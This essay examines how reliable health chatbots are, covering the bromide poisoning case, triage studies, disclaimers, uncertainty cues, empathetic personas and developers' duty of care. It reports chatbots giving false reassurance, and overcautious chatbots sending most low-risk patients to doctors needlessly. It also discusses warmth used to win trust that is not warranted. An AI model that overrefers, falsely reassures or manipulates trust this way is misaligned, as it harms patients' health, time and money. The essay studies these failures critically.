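Nobody caught the mistake during those three months. At first he told the hospital that he took no medicines or supplements. His doctors and poison control specialists suspected bromide because of an odd chloride reading, and he told them about the salt substitute only after his mind had cleared.

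The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. They suspect that the man had read about replacing chloride with bromide for other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, what he read may have been accurate but dangerous without a warning.

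DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, describe the man with bromide poisoning as having followed the chatbot's advice, but the case report cannot establish that he did. The experiment was his own idea, inspired by studying nutrition at college, and he might have found bromide through a search engine. The case makes it credible that a chatbot contributed to a poisoning, but a single case cannot show how often this happens.

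OpenAI responded to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* by citing its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. That disclaimer hardly fits this case, because the man had no illness to diagnose or treat and was asking about his diet. Current chatbots handle his question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) asked four chatbots the same question in October, along with five common health questions. None repeated the bromide mistake, though Illingworth found that the answers still left things out.

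### Needless care and rejected advice

A chatbot can also send people to the doctor unnecessarily. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended an appointment in 83 of 128 responses (64.8 percent) to patients who could safely have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. The rate was 34 percent when the case included test results or examination findings, and 95 percent when it lacked them, as most people at home do.

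Some of this caution may have been sensible. In one case, a patient had a sore throat and a mild fever. When the case included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, the chatbot always advised staying at home. Without the test, it recommended a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, often so that someone could check for strep. The researchers counted these 13 responses as errors because they used the same correct answer for both versions.

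Needless visits still use up patients' time and money, as well as appointments that ill people need. Patients may worry while they wait, and a test may find a harmless abnormality that leads to more tests. The triage studies did not measure anxiety, so its extent is unknown.

If the invented example also included 90,000 people with minor complaints, and the chatbot sent 5 percent of them to a doctor unnecessarily, there would be 4,500 needless visits. If the developer then made the chatbot more cautious, so that false reassurances halved and needless visits doubled, there would be 15 fewer injuries and 4,500 more visits, or 300 for each injury prevented. That could be a good trade-off if the injuries were strokes, but a poor one if the extra visits made other seriously ill people wait.

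In the hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot's caution changed the care patients received. Few patients with access used the chatbot, so the effects on users were much larger than the averages given earlier. Using it lowered the chance of a prescription by an estimated 27 percentage points and raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 16. These estimates assume that being offered the chatbot didn't affect people who ignored it. The changes came mainly from doctors who said they were open to patients' input. In the following months, the effect on prescriptions faded, but patients given access were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have tests.

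Total spending did not change, since patients spent less on medicines and slightly more on tests. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, a result of borderline statistical significance. They may have been healthier or gone elsewhere. They also reported being less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, though they kept appointments, bought medicines and completed tests about as often as other patients. These results do not establish whether patients were better off overall.

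People can also be harmed by rejecting a chatbot's good advice. In the invented example, 9,500 of the 10,000 people with urgent symptoms get the right answer. If 2 percent of them dismiss it and stay at home, 190 people delay care. At the same one-in-five rate, 38 of them are injured, more than the 30 injured after false reassurance. Those 38 people would have avoided injury if they had believed the chatbot, although it didn't cause their injuries.

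A blanket warning to distrust chatbots could therefore cause more injuries than it prevents. Suppose it lowers acceptance of false reassurance from 60 to 40 percent, which prevents 10 injuries, but raises the share of people who dismiss correct advice from 2 to 3 percent. Then 285 people would ignore good advice and 57 of them would be injured as a result, which is 19 more than without the warning and a net increase of nine injuries.

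### A doctor, a web search or no care

Whether a chatbot does more good than harm depends on what its users would have done without it. In the invented example, 68 of the 10,000 people with urgent symptoms are injured, counting both those who believed bad advice and those who rejected good advice. If they had no access to care or advice, perhaps 1,000 would have stayed at home too long, and 200 of them would have been injured. If they could all have phoned a nurse, perhaps only 100 would have delayed, with 20 injuries. The chatbot therefore prevents 132 injuries in the first case and adds 48 in the second.

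NOHARM compares the systems with an imaginary doctor who did nothing in any of the 100 cases. That doctor would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of them, more than any system tested. But these were cases that a doctor had already thought worth asking a specialist about, and doing nothing is much safer for a minor illness such as an ordinary cold.

The evidence comparing chatbots with web searches is older and less favourable to chatbots. In the Oxford trial, people who used search engines did at least as well as those who used chatbots. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* tested several systems on the details of 37 emergency patients. The triage advice was unsafe for 14 percent of patients with the Ada symptom-checking app, 19 percent with WebMD's symptom checker, 22 percent with ChatGPT 4.0 and 41 percent with ChatGPT 3.5. Neither study shows how today's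 models compare. The distinction between web searches and chatbots is also fading, because Google now puts AI summaries above its search results for health questions, as DeVerna and colleagues note.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares AI models with doctors. Physicians wrote answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then judged these against answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which was available to free users, above the physicians, and found that it less often missed a red flag or failed to refer someone to care when needed.

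The comparison is strong evidence about the quality of written answers, but it did not include the other things a doctor who sees a patient can do, such as press on the abdomen, order a scan or phone the next day. OpenAI also reports that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71 percent in two months. It does not give the starting share, so readers cannot tell whether the fall was from 10 percent to 2.9 percent or from 0.1 percent to 0.029 percent.

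The best evidence that chatbots improve the quality of care comes from trials in which doctors use them, such as the NOHARM study, but the researchers scored written plans rather than patients' health. For people who use chatbots at home, the argued benefit is largely access. DeVerna and colleagues point out that chatbots explain medical language plainly, answer at any hour and may be the only advice some people can afford. They add that answers in languages other than English are substantially less accurate, so some of the people with the fewest alternatives get less accurate advice. Even Nadkarni, whose team found the missed emergencies, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real".

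A current chatbot is probably better than nothing for someone who would otherwise ignore a worrying symptom. But the evidence does not support using one instead of calling an available clinician when the symptom might be urgent.

### Why nobody knows the injury rate

Researchers cannot work out how often chatbots injure people because they can count neither the injuries nor the people at risk. DeVerna and colleagues explain that the injuries stay hidden because only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, whereas a doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart and a harmful drug can generate a report to a regulator. A woman whose cancer is diagnosed late may never connect the delay with a reassuring chatbot answer she read months before. The bromide case came to light only because the patient recovered enough to explain what he had done. Lawsuits such as the Florida pastor's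 add individual allegations, but they don't show how common an injury is, since the decision to sue depends on many other things.

The number of people at risk is just as unclear, because OpenAI has not said how many of the 300 million users who ask health questions each week describe an emergency. If one in a million of those users were injured each week, there would be 300 injuries a week, spread across the world's hospitals, and probably nobody would notice a pattern.

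DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users a right to their own health conversations, and collecting reports of harmful exchanges as regulators do for drugs. These reports would reveal new kinds of failure, but researchers would need a comparison group to tell which patients would have come to harm anyway. A trial with the usual statistical standards would need about 39,000 people with urgent symptoms in each group to reliably distinguish 30 injuries per 10,000 people from 20.

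## Warnings, stated uncertainty, sources and manner of speech

People who cannot tell whether a medical answer is right may judge it by other cues, such as a warning, an admission of doubt, a link or a friendly tone. Developers control all of these cues, and each can raise or lower trust. But a cue helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between the two and people notice the difference.

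A warning that appears under every answer cannot help users tell right answers from wrong ones. It may lead them to reject both, as in the earlier example of people with urgent symptoms.

### General disclaimers

ChatGPT and Gemini show a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. Metzger and colleagues (2024) found that disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations did not change users' trust, but the assertiveness of its style did. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), described below, cites this result.

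Newer models give medical disclaimers less often. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as disclaimers, but not suggestions to see a doctor. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3 percent of answers from the only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average was 12.4 percent for models from 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

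The reported rate of disclaimers in answers to questions about medical images fell similarly, from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025, but the study's detailed results contradict the second figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, still gave disclaimers for 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin photographs. The average across the four models was therefore about 10 percent.

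Disclaimers were also rare where mistakes can be most dangerous. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1 percent of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8 percent of answers about emergencies and 2.5 percent of answers about medicines and their interactions.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, a later study limited to mental health, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 invented cases. About 11 percent of the answers contained a disclaimer, and 85 percent recommended seeing a professional. Models gave disclaimers in 14 percent of answers to patients and family members and 6 percent of answers to clinicians. Twenty-one models gave them in under 2 percent of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91 percent. There was no clear trend from older to newer models. Sharma and colleagues also found disclaimers more often in mental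 health than in most other subjects, so the 11 percent does not show that disclaimers have become more common again since 2025.

Both teams queried the models directly, so they did not count notices that an app adds to the screen. If Metzger and colleagues are right, the decline has probably done less harm than Sharma and colleagues fear. Advice to see a doctor is more useful than a statement that the chatbot isn't a doctor, and most answers, at least in mental health, still include that advice.

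### Warnings about risks and limits

A longer warning can lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) divided 500 US adults into five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. The other four groups, 384 people in total, first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models and giving an example of a bad health answer. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2.

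Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the one-line disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how a language model produces such errors made no statistically significant difference. People's confidence about when to use a chatbot averaged 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

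The effect also depended on the task. The cards weakened people's preference for a chatbot over a web search for medical questions and for help living with an impairment. They had no significant effect for therapeutic support, companionship or advice on healthy living. For companionship, people preferred the chatbot whether or not they had read the cards.

Zhou and colleagues say the cards correct miscalibrated trust. Their best evidence is that people who knew least about language models trusted them most without the cards, and that the cards narrowed this gap. But they measured knowledge with only two quiz questions. They also did not vary whether the model's answers were right, so the experiment cannot show whether a trust rating of 3.13 was too high or 2.73 too low. Participants had just rated the importance of each risk, which may have prompted them to report less trust. Many wrote that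 they would verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

A warning can be more specific about what to do. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot. Half the students read a description with a boundary warning, which said that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care and that students in severe distress should contact a professional. Half of those who saw the warning, and half of those who didn't, read a promise to protect personal data. The average ratings of the four groups of 192, on a five-point scale, were as follows.

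| Description included | Own risk of over-reliance | Intention to seek professional help | "Calibrated trust" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither message | 3.10 | 3.34 | 3.34 |
| Privacy promise | 3.03 | 3.39 | 3.55 |
| Boundary warning | 2.66 | 3.77 | 3.49 |
| Both | 2.42 | 3.96 | 3.98 |

The boundary warning did not affect how well students thought the chatbot protected their privacy, and the privacy promise did not affect their awareness of the chatbot's limits. Together, the two messages raised "calibrated trust" by more than the sum of their separate effects, but they did not interact in this way for over-reliance.

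These results are weaker than they look, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot and the students who said they would contact a professional had just read that they should. "Calibrated trust" was a questionnaire score that combined confidence in the chatbot with awareness of its limits, so the experiment did not test whether trust matched accuracy. Still, a boundary warning has a practical advantage over "AI can make mistakes", because a student can recognise severe distress and call a counsellor without judging whether the chatbot's answer is right.

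### Stated uncertainty

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer, and the wording affects how often people rely on that answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this effect for different opening phrases. People relied on the answer 4 percent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent after "I am certain it's". A developer could therefore greatly change reliance by editing a few words, without making the answers more accurate.

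Expressing doubt can improve users' decisions. In "I'm Not Sure, But...", Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine built on a language model. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. This seems to be because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

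Whether a real chatbot would produce the same benefit depends on when it expresses doubt. If it says "I'm not sure" as often before right answers as before wrong ones, the phrase works like a general disclaimer. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, in which the wording followed the model's internal confidence, suggests that expressing doubt can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer can undo this benefit by training the model to sound confident because users like confident answers.

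### Sources and checking

Explanations let people follow a language model's reasoning, but the model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on answers, including incorrect ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced over-reliance, since people who spotted a contradiction had a reason to doubt the answer.

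Fok and Weld (2024), as summarised by Degachi and colleagues, argue that explanations help people rely on AI appropriately only if they make its output easy to verify. Suppose a chatbot says that someone on a blood thinner can take ibuprofen and adds a paragraph about how the two drugs work. A patient without medical training cannot tell whether the paragraph is true. A link to the sentence about ibuprofen in the blood thinner's package leaflet would let the patient check the answer in a few seconds.

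However, few people open the links. Degachi and colleagues gave 57 people in the EU and UK a scripted conversation with a chatbot about coffee and heart health. The chatbot gave three answers, one with a factual error, and each answer came with two links to accurate information. Participants knew that they would answer three true-or-false questions afterwards and earn a small bonus for each correct answer. Even so, 38 of the 57 clicked no links.

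Some participants said chatbots were useful because they put everything in one place. One wrote that they would "use Google" to visit another web page. The bonus was tiny and nobody's health was at stake, so patients worried about a drug might check more often. But if only a third of users open a source, links can prevent at most a third of the wrong answers from being accepted, even if everyone who clicks spots the error. This assumes that links do not affect anyone else.

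The second assumption is doubtful, because an unopened link can also raise trust. One participant was satisfied with the chatbot because it "pasted source links", but had not checked them. A link to an irrelevant page would reassure such a user as much as a link to a good one. Opening the source does not always help either. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors were much more likely to abandon a right answer when they thought a source supported the assistant's wrong one.

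Developers could make a chatbot's claims easier to check by showing the relevant sentence from the source beside each one, so that users don't have to leave the conversation. This would work only if the quotation were exact and supported the claim. Software can check whether a quotation is exact more easily than whether it supports the claim.

### Persona, warmth and human likeness

Degachi and colleagues mainly tested whether a chatbot's persona affects how often people check its sources. Half the participants saw a "scientific" version that used statistics and formal language, and half saw a "friendly" version with jokes and emojis. The persona had no significant effect on agreement with the chatbot, the number of correct answers, satisfaction or any of the four dimensions of trust. With only 57 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

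People reportedly loaded source pages more often with the friendly persona, but this result is fragile. Persona alone did not predict how many different links people clicked. Four participants loaded source pages more than 20 times each and accounted for at least two-fifths of all page loads, and the statistical model had 17 predictors for 57 people. The finding that people with low health literacy clicked more with the scientific persona has the same weakness.

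*Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* (Ouyang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects. The researchers showed 80 Chinese students 18 still images of a medical chatbot. The chatbot had a photograph of a woman's face, a cartoon face or an abstract icon. Its replies either acknowledged the user's feelings or gave the same medical information neutrally. Students trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it when its face was more human or its wording was empathetic, and the empathetic wording had the largest effect when the chatbot had the photograph.

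The face also drew attention away from the text. After adjustment for the size of each area, students looked at the photograph about three times as long as at the icon and spent 13 percent less time on the conversation beside it. Empathetic wording increased the time they spent on the conversation, perhaps only because it gave them more to read. It did not affect how long they looked at the picture, and the eye-tracking results showed no interaction between face and wording.

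All the replies contained the same medical information, so the extra trust had nothing to do with its quality. The experiment included no wrong answers, so it could not test whether a face or a kind word makes people worse at spotting them. Each student also saw every version and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

Wadhwa and colleagues' study of Indian community health workers did include wrong answers. On routine questions, workers said they would follow most of the wrong advice from a chatbot that told stories about fellow workers, but little of it from one that spoke for the health department. The researchers also tested situations where official guidance clashes with local realities, such as when a family refuses to let a woman give birth in a clinic.

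| Voice of the chatbot | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| What most local health workers do | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Stories about fellow workers | 93.8% | 100% |
| Health department | 88.9% | 7.1% |

These percentages are as rough as the earlier ones, but the difference between the last two rows is too large to dismiss. Some of the workers interviewed took a colleague's story as evidence that the advice was sound. One said she "didn't stop to think" about a routine question because the friendly chatbot had confirmed what she already did. The official tone reminded others of their training, and they compared the advice with what they had learned.

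These workers had been trained in the department's guidelines and could notice when a supposed guideline was wrong. Patients usually have no such training, so this result does not justify making medical chatbots sound official. Metzger and colleagues found that an assertive style also affects trust. The official voice may have helped the workers by prompting them to recall what they knew, and it might make someone with nothing to recall more gullible.

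### When a trust signal informs and when it manipulates

A trust signal informs people when it gives them a good reason to believe or doubt an answer. "I'm not sure" does this if the chatbot says it mostly when it is likely to be wrong, and a link does it if the page supports the claim. A developer manipulates people by using a signal to win trust that they would withdraw if they understood how the signal worked. This is close to Baier's test of whether a trust relationship would survive if each party knew what the other was relying on.

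The chatbot that told stories clearly fails. It attributed advice to a named colleague in the worker's area whom the researchers had invented. They told participants so afterwards, as an experiment should. A company that invented such a colleague for a real product would be lying about its evidence, even if the advice was correct.

Empathy is harder to judge. Suppose a woman types at midnight that her heart is racing and she is afraid she is dying. The chatbot replies that this sounds frightening and her worry makes sense, then says she is probably having a panic attack and can wait until morning. The kind words spare her some fear if the chatbot is right, but they may help persuade her to stay at home if she has a dangerous heart rhythm.

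The comfort is a benefit and does not depend on deceiving her. Warmth can also lead people to reveal things a doctor needs to know. Some of the Indian health workers said they could ask the friendly chatbot about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged, and one had stopped asking her supervisor about mistakes after he scolded her in front of colleagues. Removing all warmth from a medical chatbot could make its advice worse, because users would tell it less.

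Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that the kind words may also make the woman more confident in the diagnosis. That extra confidence would fail Baier's test, because she would lose it if she learned that the chatbot uses the same words before right and wrong answers. She might still feel comforted, since people can find a kind sentence soothing even when they know that software wrote it.

A chatbot's warm tone is not manipulative merely because it raises trust, since a doctor's good bedside manner does the same. It is manipulative if the developer relies on that extra trust to get people to accept advice they have no better reason to believe. A doctor's kindness can also make a wrong diagnosis persuasive, but it is often some evidence of concern, and a concerned doctor is more likely to examine the patient again or phone the next day. A chatbot's kindness is not evidence of any such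 follow-up unless the developer has built it in.

Separating comfort from medical claims can solve part of the problem. "It makes sense that you're worried" is about the woman's feelings and makes no claim about her heart. One of the empathetic phrases that Ouyang and colleagues used was "This is quite common, and your concern is understandable". The second half comforts her, but "This is quite common" is a claim about her symptoms that could be false. A chatbot should make such a claim only when it has the same grounds it would need in a neutral answer.

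Even sentences meant only to comfort may make the diagnosis that follows more persuasive, so a developer should measure the effect. It could show people right and wrong answers, with and without the empathetic sentences, and compare how many of each they accept. If empathy increased acceptance of wrong answers, the developer could put a plain statement of doubt next to the diagnosis, or tell the woman which symptoms mean she should call an ambulance. A company that found the effect and kept the wording because it brought users back would be exploiting their trust, whatever its original intention.

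Using warmth to persuade can also be justified. Frightened people sometimes put off going to hospital, and a kind tone might get them there. The developer can make the chatbot warmer when it recommends urgent care than when it says to wait, because wrongly staying at home is usually more dangerous than a wasted trip. It cannot reserve warmth for right answers, since it would correct any answers it knew were wrong. Most patients would probably accept the use of extra warmth to encourage urgent care if the developer explained it, so the policy passes Baier's test. It would still cause some needless visits, and a company that charged for those visits would have a motive to overuse it.

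A truthful message can also mislead if people apply it to the wrong thing. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the privacy promise alone raised the "calibrated trust" score from 3.34 to 3.55, though it contained no information about the quality of the chatbot's advice. There was no sign that it increased over-reliance. But a company that advertised its encryption to get people to believe its diagnoses would be manipulating them, even though the claim about encryption was true.

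### What a warning about one answer would need

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to adapt to the seriousness of the case, the potential for harm and the likelihood that the user will misunderstand. To help people tell right answers from wrong ones, a warning also needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong.

This estimate can come from the probability the model gave each word, or part of a word, as it wrote the answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment that recorded these probabilities and tested coloured highlighting in the model's advice. If a model gave "400" a probability of 0.5 when writing a dose in milligrams, the product could highlight that number. But a low probability may only mean that several continuations are correct, such as "200" and "400" for a drug sold in both strengths. The model may also give a high probability to a popular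 myth it has learned.

Developers can also generate several answers to the same question and check whether they agree, or ask other models to rate the answer, as in the trial of doctors using ChatGPT-5.1. These methods fail when the models make the same mistake.

Whichever method produces the scores, the developer has to test them on health questions with known answers. It has to test subjects such as doses and rashes separately, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. It must then decide which scores trigger a warning. Under the formula given earlier, an answer that could do great harm if wrong may need a warning even when it is probably right.

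Suppose a warning system catches 70 percent of wrong answers and flags 10 percent of right ones. If the chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, the system flags 70 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so 44 percent of its warnings are justified. If a better model gets 980 right, the same system flags 14 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so only one warning in eight is justified. Users may then learn to ignore the warnings, so the system has to improve along with the model. Users may also assume that an answer without a warning is safe, although the system misses 30 percent of the errors in both cases.

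The warning should also identify the doubtful claim and suggest how to check it, because many people who read the risk cards in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues decided to be careful but did not know what to do. A warning such as "Confirm this dose with a pharmacist before you take it" is easier to act on than a coloured number.

None of this catches an omission, because there is no word to highlight and no claim to rate. To catch one, the product would have to compare the conversation with a list of danger signs and ask about any the user has not mentioned, such as a headache that began suddenly.

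## What developers owe the people who rely on their systems

Asking users about danger signs and flagging doubtful claims cost a developer money, and may make its chatbot less pleasant to use. The moral argument that developers owe users such precautions anyway goes like this:

1. Anyone who invites people to rely on something they cannot check owes them reasonable care that the reliance is warranted.
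2. Developers of health chatbots invite people to rely on the answers.
3. Most people without medical training cannot check the answers.
4. So developers owe these people reasonable care that their reliance is warranted.

Drinking-water testing shows why the first premise is plausible. A family cannot taste lead, so a laboratory that offers to test their well owes them properly calibrated instruments, even if they think the laboratory is sloppy and use it only because there is no other nearby. The duty comes from inviting people to use the service, so the premise also covers the woman with the swollen ankle, who followed a chatbot's advice without trusting it.

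Reasonable care is less than a guarantee of safety, but it does require a developer to adopt a safeguard if the harm it prevents outweighs the burden it imposes. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 people had urgent symptoms and 90,000 had minor complaints. Suppose the chatbot asked each of them a question about danger signs that took 20 seconds to answer, and this halved the false reassurances without causing needless visits. The question would take users about 556 hours in total and prevent 15 injuries, or one for every 37 hours. A developer that left it out to keep conversations short would be careless. Making the chatbot more cautious would prevent the same 15 injuries but cause 4,500 needless visits, and a careful developer could reasonably decide against that.

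Liu and Liu go further and propose an "elevated duty of care" as the default for products sold directly to consumers. They would make oversight stricter where errors could be severe, urgent, hard to reverse, easy for users to act on, or widespread. They present this duty as a moral position and do not claim that experiments support it.

### Publishers, search engines and personal risk

Publishers probably owe their readers some care, even though publishers and search engines look like counterexamples to the first premise. Nobody expects the publisher of a medical encyclopedia to make sure that each reader is right to rely on it, or a search engine to vet every page it links to. But if a publisher sold a guide to wild mushrooms without having an expert read it, and the guide listed a deadly species as edible, the publisher would have done wrong, whatever the law allowed. A chatbot's developer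 owes more than a publisher because a chatbot suggests that a particular person's headache is a migraine, while an encyclopedia describes migraine and leaves readers to decide whether they have one.

Search engines are also becoming more like chatbots. Google, for example, places summaries called AI Overviews above its search results. A Guardian investigation, cited in Futurism's coverage of ChatGPT Health, found that these summaries included inaccurate health information that could endanger people who followed it. In May 2026, a Munich court barred Google from repeating falsehoods in the summaries about certain publishers. According to DeVerna and colleagues, the court reasoned that the summaries are Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite existing material into new ones. It also rejected the argument that telling users to verify the results removes the provider's responsibility.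 The ruling is preliminary and contested, and it concerned reputations, not health. Still, a chatbot also turns its sources into new statements when it answers a medical question.

Adults may take their own risks, which limits a developer's duty to them but does not remove it. A developer should inform adults' choices and then respect them. People climb mountains and refuse operations, and a developer has no business stopping them. But people can accept a risk only if they have some idea of what it is. Someone who believes a sore calf is "just a strain", without knowing it can be a sign of a blood clot, has not accepted the risk of a clot. Even a diligent adult would struggle to find out how risky ChatGPT's health answers are, because OpenAI has published how far its rate of flagged factual problems fell but not the rate itself. Some users also take risks with other people's health, as when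 a parent asks about a feverish toddler.

### Marketing and terms of use

OpenAI actively encourages people to use ChatGPT for health questions. When it announced ChatGPT Health in January, OpenAI wrote that its work with physicians had produced "support that people can trust". It also said ChatGPT would suggest moving to the health space whenever someone began a health conversation elsewhere. OpenAI says the current version may suggest during a conversation that users connect their medical provider's account, and can send an update when it detects a new trend in their Apple Health data. For the July launch, OpenAI quoted a user, Blake, who felt "less lost" in a complicated medical history.

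The contract's terms are very different. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and incorporate its *Service terms*, last updated in November.

| | Announcements and help pages | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | "support that people can trust" | Users must evaluate output for accuracy before using it |
| Purpose | Explaining lab results, tracking changes, recognizing when someone may need care | Not for diagnosing or treating any health condition |
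| Decisions | Users can take "a more active role" in their health | Users must not use output about a person to make medical decisions about them |
| If something goes wrong | Users should verify important information and talk to their provider | Users bear the "sole risk"; OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater |

The announcements include cautions, and the cap applies only as far as the law permits. But taken literally, the rule on medical decisions would forbid a woman from following ChatGPT's advice to go to hospital. OpenAI probably wrote it with employers and insurers in mind.

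A defender of the company could reply that the second premise is false because the disclaimers withdraw the invitation. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, has written that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice" but helps people understand health information. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes this statement and a lawyer, Oliver Roberts, who doubts whether such terms will be enough in court. Associated Press (2026) reports that Anthropic, which offers similar health features to some users of its Claude chatbot, also tells people not to use them for diagnosis.

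A disclaimer doesn't release a chatbot's developer from its duty to users, just as a café could not escape its duty to serve clean water by printing "not intended for drinking" on the cups. The uses a company invites depend on its whole conduct, including how it designs and advertises the product and what it knows about its customers. About a quarter of American adults have used chatbots to work out what their symptoms mean. OpenAI has physicians assess whether its models miss red flags, which would make little sense if nobody used the models to judge how ill they were. The company deserves credit for this testing, but it can't treat such use as unexpected.

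A chatbot can explain what potassium does without diagnosing anyone, so Futurism was a little unfair to call the "not intended for diagnosis" caveat "ludicrously self-defeating". A disclaimer can narrow the uses a developer invites if it names a task that users can recognise and avoid. For example, the service terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare tell clinicians not to have it analyse medical images or heart tracings, and a doctor knows when she is uploading one. The diagnosis caveat is harder to follow because a patient who asks why he is so tired may not realise that he is asking for a diagnosis.

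### Whether users can check

The evidence for the third premise is strong. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, people without medical expertise rated inaccurate answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Liu and Liu note that about 80 million Americans have limited health literacy, which makes checking answers even harder.

People can, however, ask someone who knows more. Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, interviews Jordan Dale, the hospital's chief health AI officer. Dale welcomes patients using the product as long as they show him the chat. This is sensible because AI answers often go wrong when patients leave out context, and a doctor who reads the conversation may notice what is missing. A pharmacist can also quickly answer a question about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner.

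Patients can't check the answer "you don't need to see a doctor" this way, because they would have to make the visit it says they don't need. The third premise therefore holds for some of the most dangerous mistakes, though it is false for many routine questions. For those questions, a developer can meet part of its duty by making the answers easier to check, for instance by quoting the relevant line of a package leaflet.

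### People with no doctor

Some people accept all three premises but worry about the conclusion, because a strict duty might lead developers to refuse health questions, even from people with no other source of advice. In the invented example, if nobody had any other advice or care, a developer that stopped answering would cause no injuries itself, but 132 more people would be hurt.

This is a good objection to any duty based only on the harm done by answers. Reasonable care includes weighing the harm of not answering too, so a blanket refusal is usually careless. But the objection does not justify lower standards for people with no doctor, who need more care from the developer because nobody else will catch its mistakes.

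Developers do not always give users their best model. In July, OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its strongest model yet for health and offered it to paying users, while free users had GPT-5.5 Instant. The gap may have been small, because OpenAI had found that GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well on its hardest health tests as its best models at the time. Developers don't owe everyone their best model, but the free model must be safe enough for the questions it answers. A developer could also use its best model to answer any message that suggests an emergency, whatever the user pays.

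DeVerna and colleagues are also concerned that giving imperfect chatbots to poorly served communities may weaken the incentive to provide human care. This is a reason to keep funding clinics, but it hardly justifies withholding advice from someone who is ill now and has no clinic to go to.

### What reasonable care requires

Developers should claim no more than their evidence shows. OpenAI can fairly claim that physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's written answers to those of other physicians. It can also claim to have invested heavily in testing. OpenAI says that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses by June. Physicians also wrote the scoring criteria for HealthBench, the company's test of how models respond in realistic health conversations. The criteria cover accuracy, clarity and whether the model sends people to care when it should. But none of this measures what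 happens to patients who follow the advice, so the claim of "support that people can trust" goes further than the evidence. Though less flattering, the share of emergencies that the model missed in testing would be more useful to someone deciding whether to believe its answers.

Testing also has to include patients. In the Oxford trial, people using the models named the right condition far less often than the models did alone. A test built from physician-written conversations may never include someone who reports a "terrible headache" but leaves out how suddenly it began. OpenAI had physicians test its new health product extensively before the July launch, and it had early users from January. The information it has published about those users concerns convenience, such as how often they talked about health outside the dedicated space. It could also have given some of them scripted symptoms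 and counted how many chose the right level of care.

Outside researchers can do such tests, but their results usually come late. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that there was little independent evidence on ChatGPT Health's safety when people began using it. OPB reports that when critical studies appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that one had used an older version of ChatGPT. That may well be a fair point, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and few researchers can run and publish a trial in two months. A company that replaces its models this fast should give independent testers access before each release. Otherwise, it can always object that they tested an outdated model.

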